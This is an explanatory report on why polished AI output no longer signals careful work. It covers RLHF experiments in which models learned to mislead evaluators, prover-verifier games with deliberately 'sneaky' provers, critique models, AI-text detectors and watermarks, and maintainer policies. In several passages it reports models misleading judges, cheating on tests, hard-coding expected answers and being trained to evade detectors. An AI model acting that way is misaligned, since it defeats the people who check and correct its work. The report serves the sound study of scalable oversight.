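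The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged dense code. If so, the loss of readability may be partly an artefact of the limit.

They then repaired the setup that used questions and the general reward model. Both models now received the whole passage, and Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, which couldn't handle texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering and gave the reward model new instructions describing a system for marking quotations that don't appear in the passage. Accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment, but in the repaired one it rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward.

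It is less clear which repair made the difference. As a check, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages were essential to the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, didn't return. Either the new model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it, which is hard to reconcile with the critique's summary, where missing information is the only cause given. The check also doesn't rule out a rising reward with flat accuracy, which is closer to what Wen and colleagues found with human approval.

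Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific reward model that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although that model lacked the same information. They made only some exploratory checks on programming. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, more than their academic budget could easily support.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They still consider the effect unintended, because they hadn't instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that judges in earlier research hadn't had the full text either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a tool for checking quotations, and that the original paper doesn't mention these design choices. An appendix table in the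 original paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission or say that the code shortened anything.

The reply is partly convincing, because hurried people do skip most of a long text. But the evaluators in the human study had the passage and three minutes to search it, much more than the reward models had.

### What the experiment still supports

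It is still true that people who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from those particular models after training. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, since a competent developer would try to give both models enough information to recognise a right answer. The size of the effect is probably inflated too.

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The experiment suggests we should expect it when the judge can't check an answer, because training can then improve only how the answer comes across. Someone who rates an AI's work in a field they don't know is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the passage.

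Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. Two of these methods are directly relevant to polish. One trains a model to produce work that is easier to check, and the other gives the reviewer a second model that points out flaws.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A solution is legible if a reader can follow it well enough to notice any mistakes. Legible work often looks polished, but polish can also make mistakes harder to notice.

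Even a perfect reward for correctness can make a model's work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

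One proposed remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, whose initial training took about a thousandth as much computation. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Training rewards the prover for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that works in one round tends to fail in the next.

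In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the idealised game has both properties, though real models only approximate this ideal.

Training compares the verifier's score for each solution with the average for several solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. A solution above the average gets the difference if it suits the prover's role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. The scores in this table are invented.

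| Solution | Verifier's score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Right but unconvincing | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong but slightly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, the prover earns less reward for a correct but unconvincing solution than for an incorrect but slightly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues prioritized convincingness over correctness because training worked better that way, but this may have made the prover somewhat less accurate.

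To find out whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 trainers 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the original model. The prover had gained about half as much accuracy as training for correctness alone produced, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

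That study used only the helpful prover's solutions, so it shows how well people catch honest mistakes. The evidence on deliberate mistakes comes from a pilot with ten trainers, who found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch. The trainers saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

An example from OpenAI shows how the sneaky solutions changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, so a reader has to check it against the question to find the mistake.

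Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers on the verifier's approval alone, as in ordinary RLHF, and stopped each round only once accuracy fell below 20%. This is cleaner evidence that pressure for approval can destroy correctness than Wen and colleagues' experiment, although the pressure was extreme and the judge was a model. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes made it harder to fool but didn't noticeably help people in the pilot.

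### How a verifier can mistake format for correctness

In the verifier's training data, most of the helpful prover's solutions are right and most of the sneaky prover's are wrong. If the two provers format their solutions differently, the verifier can do well by recognising the format, without learning much mathematics. Maintainers who treated tests as a sign of a careful author relied on a similar correlation.

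To measure this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell which role a solution came from. By the end of the first round it could tell almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance, so the detectable differences had mostly disappeared. With a different reward that put correctness first, the differences persisted throughout, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool.

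A verifier that is too weak can do more damage. When the verifier was a tenth of the usual size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into exaggerated imitations of polished work. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with repeated promises to define useful notation and ended with the answer that he paid 385 dollars.

The method also needs problems with known answers, but developers use reward models mostly for problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on a diverse set of problems could make a model's other work more legible too, but they used only one set of school mathematics problems and didn't test this.

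### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a version of the older method 22.3%.

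Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method may have been at a disadvantage because its prover could not reason before writing the solution. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did no human study, so these changes might help people find errors or might only make the solutions look tidier.

A translator that keeps the solver's answer has to present wrong answers as well as right ones. In the theoretical version of the game, it receives a higher reward for a more convincing presentation even when the answer is wrong, so the reader depends entirely on the verifier to reject wrong answers.

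*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly used such games to train models. It describes one exception, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the model about each answer at the time of use. A hand-written verifier can ignore style completely, but someone has to know how to write it. A person acting as the verifier may misjudge the result even with exact instructions.

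### Models that write critiques

Critique models help the reviewer without changing the work. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this to code with CriticGPT, another model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. The researchers asked them to use bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

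CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews and not knowing particular libraries, and think some experts could beat the model. For bugs that ChatGPT itself had introduced, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

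Critics also report bugs that don't exist. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them, they wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT working alone. These results concern the quality of the written critiques, so they don't show how much more often an assisted reviewer would correctly accept or reject the code.

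*EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to measuring people's final judgements, though its subject was teaching videos. Experts rated the videos with and without help from an AI judge, and the help reduced their average error from 0.87 to 0.73. The improvement was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10, when the correct rating was defined in other ways. The researchers also planted errors in the AI's output. Experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct output in 77% of comparisons; 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. The study reports that errors misdirected experts 17% of the time.

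Help can also strengthen what a reviewer already believes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats this as a separate challenge for scalable oversight. In one of its two studies, GPT-4 wrote long answers and then guided some of the people checking them. A model that misinterprets something in its answer may well repeat the error in its advice, just as a coding agent can build the same misinterpretation into both its code and its tests.

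### Whether style sways critics and their users

People may also give a well-written critique more credit than it deserves. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects which critiques people prefer, and that raters may struggle to confirm obscure claims or notice what a critique has missed. They hid known bugs partly to get around this, because a rater can check whether a critique mentions a particular bug. The number of hidden bugs caught is therefore stronger evidence than the 63% preference. But CriticGPT was still trained on overall ratings, which took style into account, so it could have picked up the same kinds of bias as any model trained on a reward model's scores.

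Longer critiques mention more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating many candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus produces a longer list of problems, and the reviewer then has to work out which of them are real.

AI overseers can also respond to signs of diligence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether a visible record of procedure affects how AI systems judge 19 compliance cases. The record shifted the threshold for reaching a verdict in three of the five systems but had little effect on the other two, which came from the same developer. The systems still caught nearly every violation, but the evidence was in plain view each time, so the study leaves open whether a tidy record could hide a buried error. It also didn't test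 human overseers.

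## Whether knowing that a machine wrote something helps

Reviewers can no longer identify careful authors by their polish, so they might instead ask whether a machine did the work and treat that as a warning sign, as they once treated sloppiness. This works only if they can find out that a machine was involved, if knowing this improves their decisions, and if machine work really is worse or more dangerous than other work. Detectors have become good at recognising machine-written prose but are much less reliable for code. The benefit of knowing seems to depend on the reviewer's task, and machine authorship is weaker evidence about quality as more people use AI.

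### How detectors recognise machine prose

Language models mostly choose likely words, so their writing tends to look unsurprising to another language model. The simplest detector described in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) averages the log of each word's probability:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(word | the words before it)

A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text, but people who write in stock phrases, as many do in abstracts and cover letters, can also get high scores. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram are neural networks trained on many examples of human and machine writing. Pangram's developers pair human samples with very similar machine ones, which makes it harder for the detector to rely on topic or format.

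In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both products classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts without a mistake. With only 200 human texts, though, the false positive rate (the share of human texts that a detector flags) could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the general-purpose models did just as well. General-purpose models gained this ability recently. GPT-4o, from 2024, was only slightly better than guessing.

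Mixed authorship is harder to detect. When AI had rewritten or polished a person's text, Claude Fable 5.2 detected the AI prose in 81% of cases. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI prose, because some of these texts differed from the original in only about 2% of their words.

### Detectors that fall behind

A detector's accuracy can also fall sharply when a new model comes out. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

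Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Training on the newest models didn't solve the problem either, because detectors trained on versions of GPT-5.6 caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

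A journal could run a separate detector for each of the 23 versions. If their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 21% of human abstracts (1 − 0.99²³). The mistakes overlapped, so the actual figure was 11.9%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram 3.3.2, which the company has since retired, flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

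### How many accusations would be false

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 abstracts, 9,000 written by people and 1,000 rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. The table applies the error rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured.

| Screening method | Human abstracts flagged | AI rewrites flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors | 1,071 | 986 | 52% |
| One detector trained on all versions | 72 | 662 | 10% |
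| Pangram 3.3.2 | about 2 | about 202 | about 1% |

With the separate detectors, more than half the accused authors would be innocent, even though the method catches nearly every rewrite. If AI had rewritten only 100 of the 10,000 abstracts, 92% of the accusations would be false, because detectors with the same error rates would be checking many more innocent authors and far fewer guilty ones.

Nearly all the abstracts Pangram flagged as AI-written would be flagged correctly, but a pass would be only weak evidence that a human wrote the abstract. About 8% of the abstracts it passed would be AI rewrites, compared with 10% of all those submitted.

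Some institutions already act on such results. Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) without review. If the false positive rate of 1 in 5,000 for old abstracts also holds for whole papers by current authors, even one wrong rejection would be unlikely.

The false positive rate also depends on how strictly an institution reads the results. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and lower-confidence ones. False positives may also be more common among non-native English speakers, since Nakajima and Mizuno cite evidence that some detectors flag them more often. The people with the most to gain from help with their English may therefore also face the most suspicion.

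### Why code is harder

Programmers have less freedom than essayists. The rules of a programming language determine much of what they type, and many projects use tools that give everyone's code the same layout. Code therefore probably contains fewer traces of its author than an essay does.

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of machine-written code on two million samples involving 77 models and nine programming languages. Some tests used languages or kinds of software absent from the detectors' training data. Others included code that a person had started and a model had finished or rewritten. The researchers concluded that the detectors' performance was "far below practical usability", especially in these cases.

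They also describe an easier test on which the best detectors scored above 80% on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of AI code caught. A detector with 80% on both shares would be wrong about one flag in five and miss one AI sample in five. That might be accurate enough to estimate how much AI code a large project contains, but not to accuse a contributor.

The question of whether a machine wrote something may also have no simple answer for a detector to find. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* points out that one pull request can combine AI generation with human prompting, editing and testing, which a reviewer can't easily separate.

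### Watermarks and signed records

Detectors infer a text's origin from its style. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the model's developer puts there deliberately. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each word, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate how far the total exceeds chance:

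*z* = (green words − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

A 200-word text would contain about 100 green words by chance. A count of 130 gives a *z* of 4.2, which fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary texts would reach. If someone paraphrases half the text, the count falls to about 115 and *z* to 2.1, which about one in 50 ordinary texts would reach.

Watermarks work best on long, unedited text. They are weaker in code, where there is often only one sensible next word. They also depend on the developer's cooperation, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can usually turn the watermark off. A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model was involved, but the absence of one is very weak evidence of human work.

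Signed records give evidence of a file's origin that doesn't depend on its style. C2PA, a standard for images, video and sound, lets a camera or editing program attach a record of how it made or changed a file. A cryptographic signature shows who vouched for the record and whether anyone has altered the file since. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. The record can also be accurate but misleading, for example if someone uses a trustworthy camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen.

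SLSA, a framework for software, covers how source code becomes a finished program. The service that builds the program signs a statement of which source it used and how it built the program. This protects users if someone swaps the program for another after the build, but it doesn't show who wrote the source or whether it is safe.

The xz backdoor shows the value and the limits of such a record. The compromised releases contained a malicious build script that wasn't in the project's public repository. A signed build record could have exposed the mismatch if anyone had checked it. But Jia Tan could also change the repository, and if the script had been there too, the record would have been accurate and there would have been no mismatch to find.

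### What maintainers go by

Maintainers have neither a reliable detector nor a signed record of authorship for most pull requests. To study what maintainers do instead, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with titles or labels containing terms such as "slop" or "AI spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786.

The earliest flagged request dates from July 2024. No month had more than five until September 2025, which had 13, followed by 50 in October. The monthly total reached 62 in January 2026 and peaked at 342 in May, then stayed almost as high in June and July. Some of the rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". The flagged requests came from only 76 projects, and two, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python toolkit Click, accounted for 42%. Other projects may get just as much slop and close it without using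 the word.

Contributors disclosed their use of AI at the outset in 14% of cases and admitted it in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Penalties for AI use could make disclosure even rarer, because they fall only on people who admit it.

Projects merged only 11 of the flagged requests. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours, often without explanation. According to the paper's summary, most got no reason, but its table lists only 439 of 1,779, about a quarter, as having none. That is still more than for any single reason, and 339 of the 439 came from Transformers and Click.

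When maintainers gave reasons, many were about the work itself. They called 122 requests nonsensical and 92 pointless, and said that 64 didn't fix the underlying problem. In 117 cases the reason was just that the request looked AI-generated, and automated tools gave much the same reason in another 54. Only seven flags were based on a direct trace, such as an AI system's signature on the code.

The study didn't independently check whether AI had written the flagged work. Authors protested in 4.1% of cases, and some insisted they hadn't used AI. Hunches about AI use are probably unreliable, since the recruiters in the cover-letter experiment identified AI help no better than chance.

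### Experiments that told reviewers who wrote the code

Programmers can miss AI authorship even after working closely with the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people three Java programs containing mistakes by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. They told half the participants where the code came from, and 11 of the other 14 never realised it came from an AI.

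The informed group fixed about seven of the 12 bugs (57.7%) and the other group about five (44.6%). The informed participants also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few participants, and several of the differences in behaviour were not statistically significant.

A much larger experiment found no such benefit. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a code change and accept or reject a suggested revision included in it. The researchers varied whether the label named a human or an AI, how complex the code was, and whether the revision was correct. The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but complexity did. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

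An experiment from before modern coding agents did find a bias. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 37 students real pull requests while scanning their brains. People had written all the code, but the researchers randomly labelled it as the work of a man, a woman or an automated repair tool. Participants saw the supposed author for five seconds and then had 25 seconds to review the change.

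Participants accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. The differences were statistically significant overall, but the gap between the machine and male labels is small enough to be chance. The brain-imaging analysis compared only responses to the male and female labels, so it doesn't show how participants responded to the machine label. When asked afterwards to compare human and machine code, participants criticised the supposed machine code 23 times and favoured it eight times, even though no machine had written any of it.

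Distrust of machines isn't universal. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), participants reviewed patches differently depending on the stated author, but were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how much people could do with the label. Tang and colleagues gave participants up to 20 minutes per program to find and repair mistakes, which left time to act on a suspicion. In the brain scanner, a suspicious student had 25 seconds and could do little except reject the change.

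Tang and colleagues' experiment was also the only one in which the label was useful information, because an AI really had made the mistakes. These included some that people seldom make, such as writing a test's expected answers into the program or giving a lion feathers. Several participants said they trusted Copilot's syntax more than its logic, so knowing the source could help them decide where to look. Singh and colleagues controlled for correctness, so the AI label gave no clue about whether a revision was right. In the 2020 experiment, the machine label was always false. Those two studies could detect prejudice for or against machines but could not show whether accurate information helps.

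Accurately labeling work as machine-generated probably helps a reviewer who has time to investigate and knows how the tool tends to fail. The evidence for this is one experiment with 28 people and an early version of Copilot. Advice about where to look also goes out of date as models improve, so a reviewer who expects absurd errors may be less prepared for a subtle design flaw.

### Whether machine authorship predicts quality

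Machine-written work can still be worse on average. LeadDev describes a year-long study of 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company, in which AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked approval. The AI-generated code was reasonably correct but wasted computing power and memory. Reviewers' distrust, which surveys have found to be common, could explain some of the extra objections, but it can't explain the waste.

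How much a maintainer should infer from a contributor's use of AI depends on who else uses it. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of contributors are careless, and that when AI was new, half of the careless contributors used it but only 5% of the careful ones did. An AI-assisted pull request then had a 71% chance of coming from a careless contributor. Now suppose that 95% of careless contributors and 75% of careful ones use AI. The chance falls to 24%, only slightly above the 20% for all pull requests.

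About 79% of contributors in this example now use AI, close to de Icaza's estimate for SwiftTerm. A maintainer who treated AI use as a warning would be suspicious of 79 pull requests in every 100, 60 of them from careful people.

A reliable sign that nobody had used AI would be more informative, since only about 5% of work with that sign would be careless. But careless people could claim not to have used AI.

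### Whether it predicts intent

Machine authorship is much weaker evidence of bad intent. In the slop study, maintainers suspected malicious code in only three of the 1,779 pull requests. They may have missed some, but their flags were overwhelmingly complaints about wasted time.

A determined attacker can also write the code without AI. Jia Tan spent years building trust, starting before ChatGPT existed, and an accurate "human" label would have given Collin false reassurance. A casual attacker will probably use AI, but so will most honest contributors.

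Knowing which AI system did the work is more useful for judging that system's aims than knowing only that a machine did it. In Gray Swan's tests, some agents cheated in under 1% of runs and others in more than half. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the developer behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model they tested identified more than 35% of texts from other developers' models. Even knowing the developer isn't enough, because Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

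Desai and colleagues also found that models can sometimes name a human author from a single text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference. Models can do this for people who have published a lot online, but hardly at all for unknown writers. A maintainer would therefore get the least help with newcomers, whom they know least about.

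### Roughness as a sign of human work

If reviewers become suspicious of fluent work, typos and abrupt comments may start to look reassuring. Some projects in the slop study already look for signs of human involvement. One allowed AI-written code but required a person to write the description. Another used an automated tool that asked contributors to prove they were human with a screenshot or video.

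Roughness is a poor signal because it is as easy to fake as polish. A careless person can ask an agent for short sentences, sparse comments and a couple of spelling mistakes. In Spence's terms, no amount of roughness can separate careless people from careful ones, because faking it takes the careless no more effort.

Models can also be trained to write more like people. Orel and colleagues tested their detectors on code from models trained this way on pairs of human and AI solutions, and the detectors performed poorly on it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) is about making models' prose less recognisable. A developer could also use a detector's score as a training reward, which would teach a model to avoid the features that the detector picks up. Muse-Glimmer was given no special instruction to evade detection, and most of its rewrites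 still got past Pangram 3.3.2.

Disguising the prose may not hide where the ideas came from. The study by Desai and colleagues included about 50 stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of them, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. The origin of a bug fix may be harder to detect, because a fix contains far less invention than a story and two competent programmers may arrive at the same one.

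Rewarding roughness would also make the work worse. Contributors who wanted to seem human would have a reason to leave out explanations and tests that the next maintainer needs, and people who write well would have to choose between writing badly and looking like a machine.

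## Evidence that can replace polish

Since roughness can't replace polish as evidence of care, reviewers need something else to go on. Three questions help to judge whatever they might ask for:

1. Does it still cost careless senders more than careful ones?
2. Does it cost hostile senders more than well-meaning ones?
3. Can AI make it cheap?

The first question applies Spence's condition to care instead of ability. The second needs its own answer because a patient attacker is also careful and will meet most demands that a conscientious volunteer would meet. The third is about how long the first two answers will remain true. Cost here includes effort, the risk of exposure, and the opportunities a sender gives up.

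Projects and conferences are trying five replacements for polish: checks the author didn't write, explanations by a person, track records, limits on volume, and a named owner for each change. Apache DataFusion has tried some version of most of them.

### What DataFusion changed in 2026

DataFusion's queue had grown to 500 open pull requests by mid-October. Lamb reports that one account opened 12 in under three hours on 3 September. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some sent over 500 in all. Lamb concluded that most of the new work came from short prompts and that its senders had checked it barely or not at all, though most of them probably meant well.

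Lamb used to feel that Apache DataFusion owed a review to anyone who had learned enough to open a pull request. The new rules try to stop reviewers from spending far more effort on a change than its author did. People without the right to change the code can have only three pull requests open for review at once. The project turns away fully autonomous agents but still welcomes AI help with what its contributor guide calls "meaningful, task-specific human supervision". A script identifies unusually prolific authors, and maintainers close their pull requests if those authors ignore comments or reply with plainly unedited agent output. Automated tests now use the contributor's GitHub computing-time allowance instead of the project's.

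The change to testing had the clearest result. On some days that autumn, tests had waited more than seven hours to start, and afterwards they started within minutes. The number of open pull requests was still climbing at the start of December, and Lamb doesn't expect the growth to stop. The queue might have grown faster without the cap and the closures, but there is no comparison to show this.

### Checks the author did not write

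Tests written by someone other than the author can expose a misreading like the one behind the library's fines. Careless authors fail such tests more often than careful ones and then have to fix their code. An agent can make those fixes in minutes, so passing is no longer evidence of effort, though it is still evidence of how the code behaves if the agent couldn't see the tests and write code just to satisfy them.

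In reproduction, someone other than the author triggers the bug in the old version and confirms that it is gone in the new one, which checks the problem as well as the fix. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how agents trigger the reported bug in Astro, a toolkit for building websites, and propose a fix. The user who reported the bug then tries the fix before any maintainer looks at it, and is likely to notice if the agent has solved the wrong problem.

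Human review also seems to be worthwhile when it uses evidence from outside the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied code review at Bashi AI, a credit-analysis software start-up where Manji is technical lead. The other two engineers there both said that their reviews had mattered when they compared a change with something beyond its own text, such as real data or extreme values. One of them took a test that had passed the automatic checks and ran it five times, and it failed three times. That engineer saw little value in reapproving unchanged code, and the other saw little in reading a change on its own, "like a model would". Two people who report to the researcher are thin evidence, but their answers are consistent with the problem of shared misreadings.

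Formal proof is the evidence that depends least on who wrote it. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but the checker still rejects false ones. Somebody still has to state what the proof should establish, though. The library's agent could prove that its function always returns 20 cents × max(0, days late − 3), and the library would still undercharge because the formula itself is wrong.

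These checks do little to stop an attacker, who can leave every tested behaviour intact and add something nobody thought to test. A proof rules out a backdoor only if its statement covers whatever the backdoor does. Signed build records can also be accurate even when the program's source is malicious.

### Explanations by a person

A reviewer can also check the author by asking for an explanation. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made this a condition of submitting to its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the programme committee's concern that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. An author might then be unable to answer basic questions at the conference.

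Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result, its context and the ideas behind the proof. AI may help with the slides and editing, but a listed author has to give the talk and be visible in it. Production quality doesn't count. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

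Someone who understands a proof can record such a talk in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't has to learn the proof first or read out a script. AI makes both easier. An author who learns the proof from a model really does understand it, but one who reads out a model's script may show only that they can read. Reviewers can't easily tell these cases apart from a recording because they can't interrupt it with a question. Live questions would be a better test but would take far more of reviewers' time. Even watching every video once would take almost 700 hours, at 25 minutes for each of the 1,665 papers on STOC's public list.

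Speaking is also harder for some careful people than for others, including those working in a second language. The instruction to ignore production quality helps a little, and the STOC call for papers lets authors ask for exceptions. Authors won't hear the committee's decisions until 1 February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the videos help.

Maintainers mostly ask for explanations in writing. Lamb describes a pull request to DataFusion with very long code comments. The change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb asked the contributor, over a few rounds, to read the comments and put them in their own words. In another case, requests for clearer tests helped reduce a change of more than 1,200 lines to 191. Lamb chose these examples because they went well, so they are better evidence that insisting on clarity improves the code than that it identifies good contributors.

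Written explanation is also the easiest kind for AI to fake. Lamb often gets what look like unedited AI replies to review comments within minutes. In January 2026, a mailing list participant complained that some contributors didn't understand their generated code and, when asked about it, had a model write more incorrect commentary. Someone signing as Andrew, presumably Lamb, replied that this had happened at DataFusion too. Contributors' sincere assurances that they understand their code may not be much more reliable. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, warns in its contribution policy that people overestimate how well they understand code that an agent wrote for them.

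None of this stops a competent attacker, who understands the change and can explain all of it except the hidden part. A video is somewhat riskier than a comment for an attacker using an invented name, because it requires a face and a voice, though these can also be faked.

### Track records and vouching

Lamb now gives priority to four groups: people who use the software, people who have contributed before, people whose change another contributor has already approved, and people with a GitHub account more than a year old and a reasonable history elsewhere. Past contributions and another contributor's approval give a reviewer information that a single pull request can't. Somebody who has answered criticism and fixed mistakes before will probably do so again, and a contributor who approves a stranger's work risks some of their own reputation.

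Reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* put more weight on what a newcomer does during the review. They rated ten signals that might make a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. The table gives the share who called each signal highly or extremely influential.

| Signal from a newcomer | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Responds professionally to first feedback | 82.4% |
| Gives testing evidence beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
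| Keeps the change to a suitable size | 77.8% |
| Responds to failed checks or automated comments | 71.5% |
| Has an active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| Says they intend to contribute more | 21.3% |

According to the study, responding well to feedback is the top signal because people can hardly do it without understanding their change. That may once have been true, but Lamb's experience of instant AI replies suggests the signal is losing its value, and a better model will write better replies. The figures also describe what reviewers say persuades them, which may differ from what does. Maintainers in 2014 said that track record mattered little to them, but their decisions strongly favoured people they knew.

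If earlier reviewers did their job, a record of merged work is harder for a careless person to build than for a careful one. But every newcomer lacks a record, however careful, so judging people by their record separates old contributors from new ones more reliably than careful from careless. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) openly accepts this drawback for Godot, a free game engine. People with three or fewer merged pull requests need permission before they propose a new feature or a major reorganisation. They can start with bug fixes and documentation, which is meant to teach them the code and let maintainers get to know them. ezyang would be stricter, giving each stranger one chance at a maintainer's attention and then expecting a signal that takes more effort.

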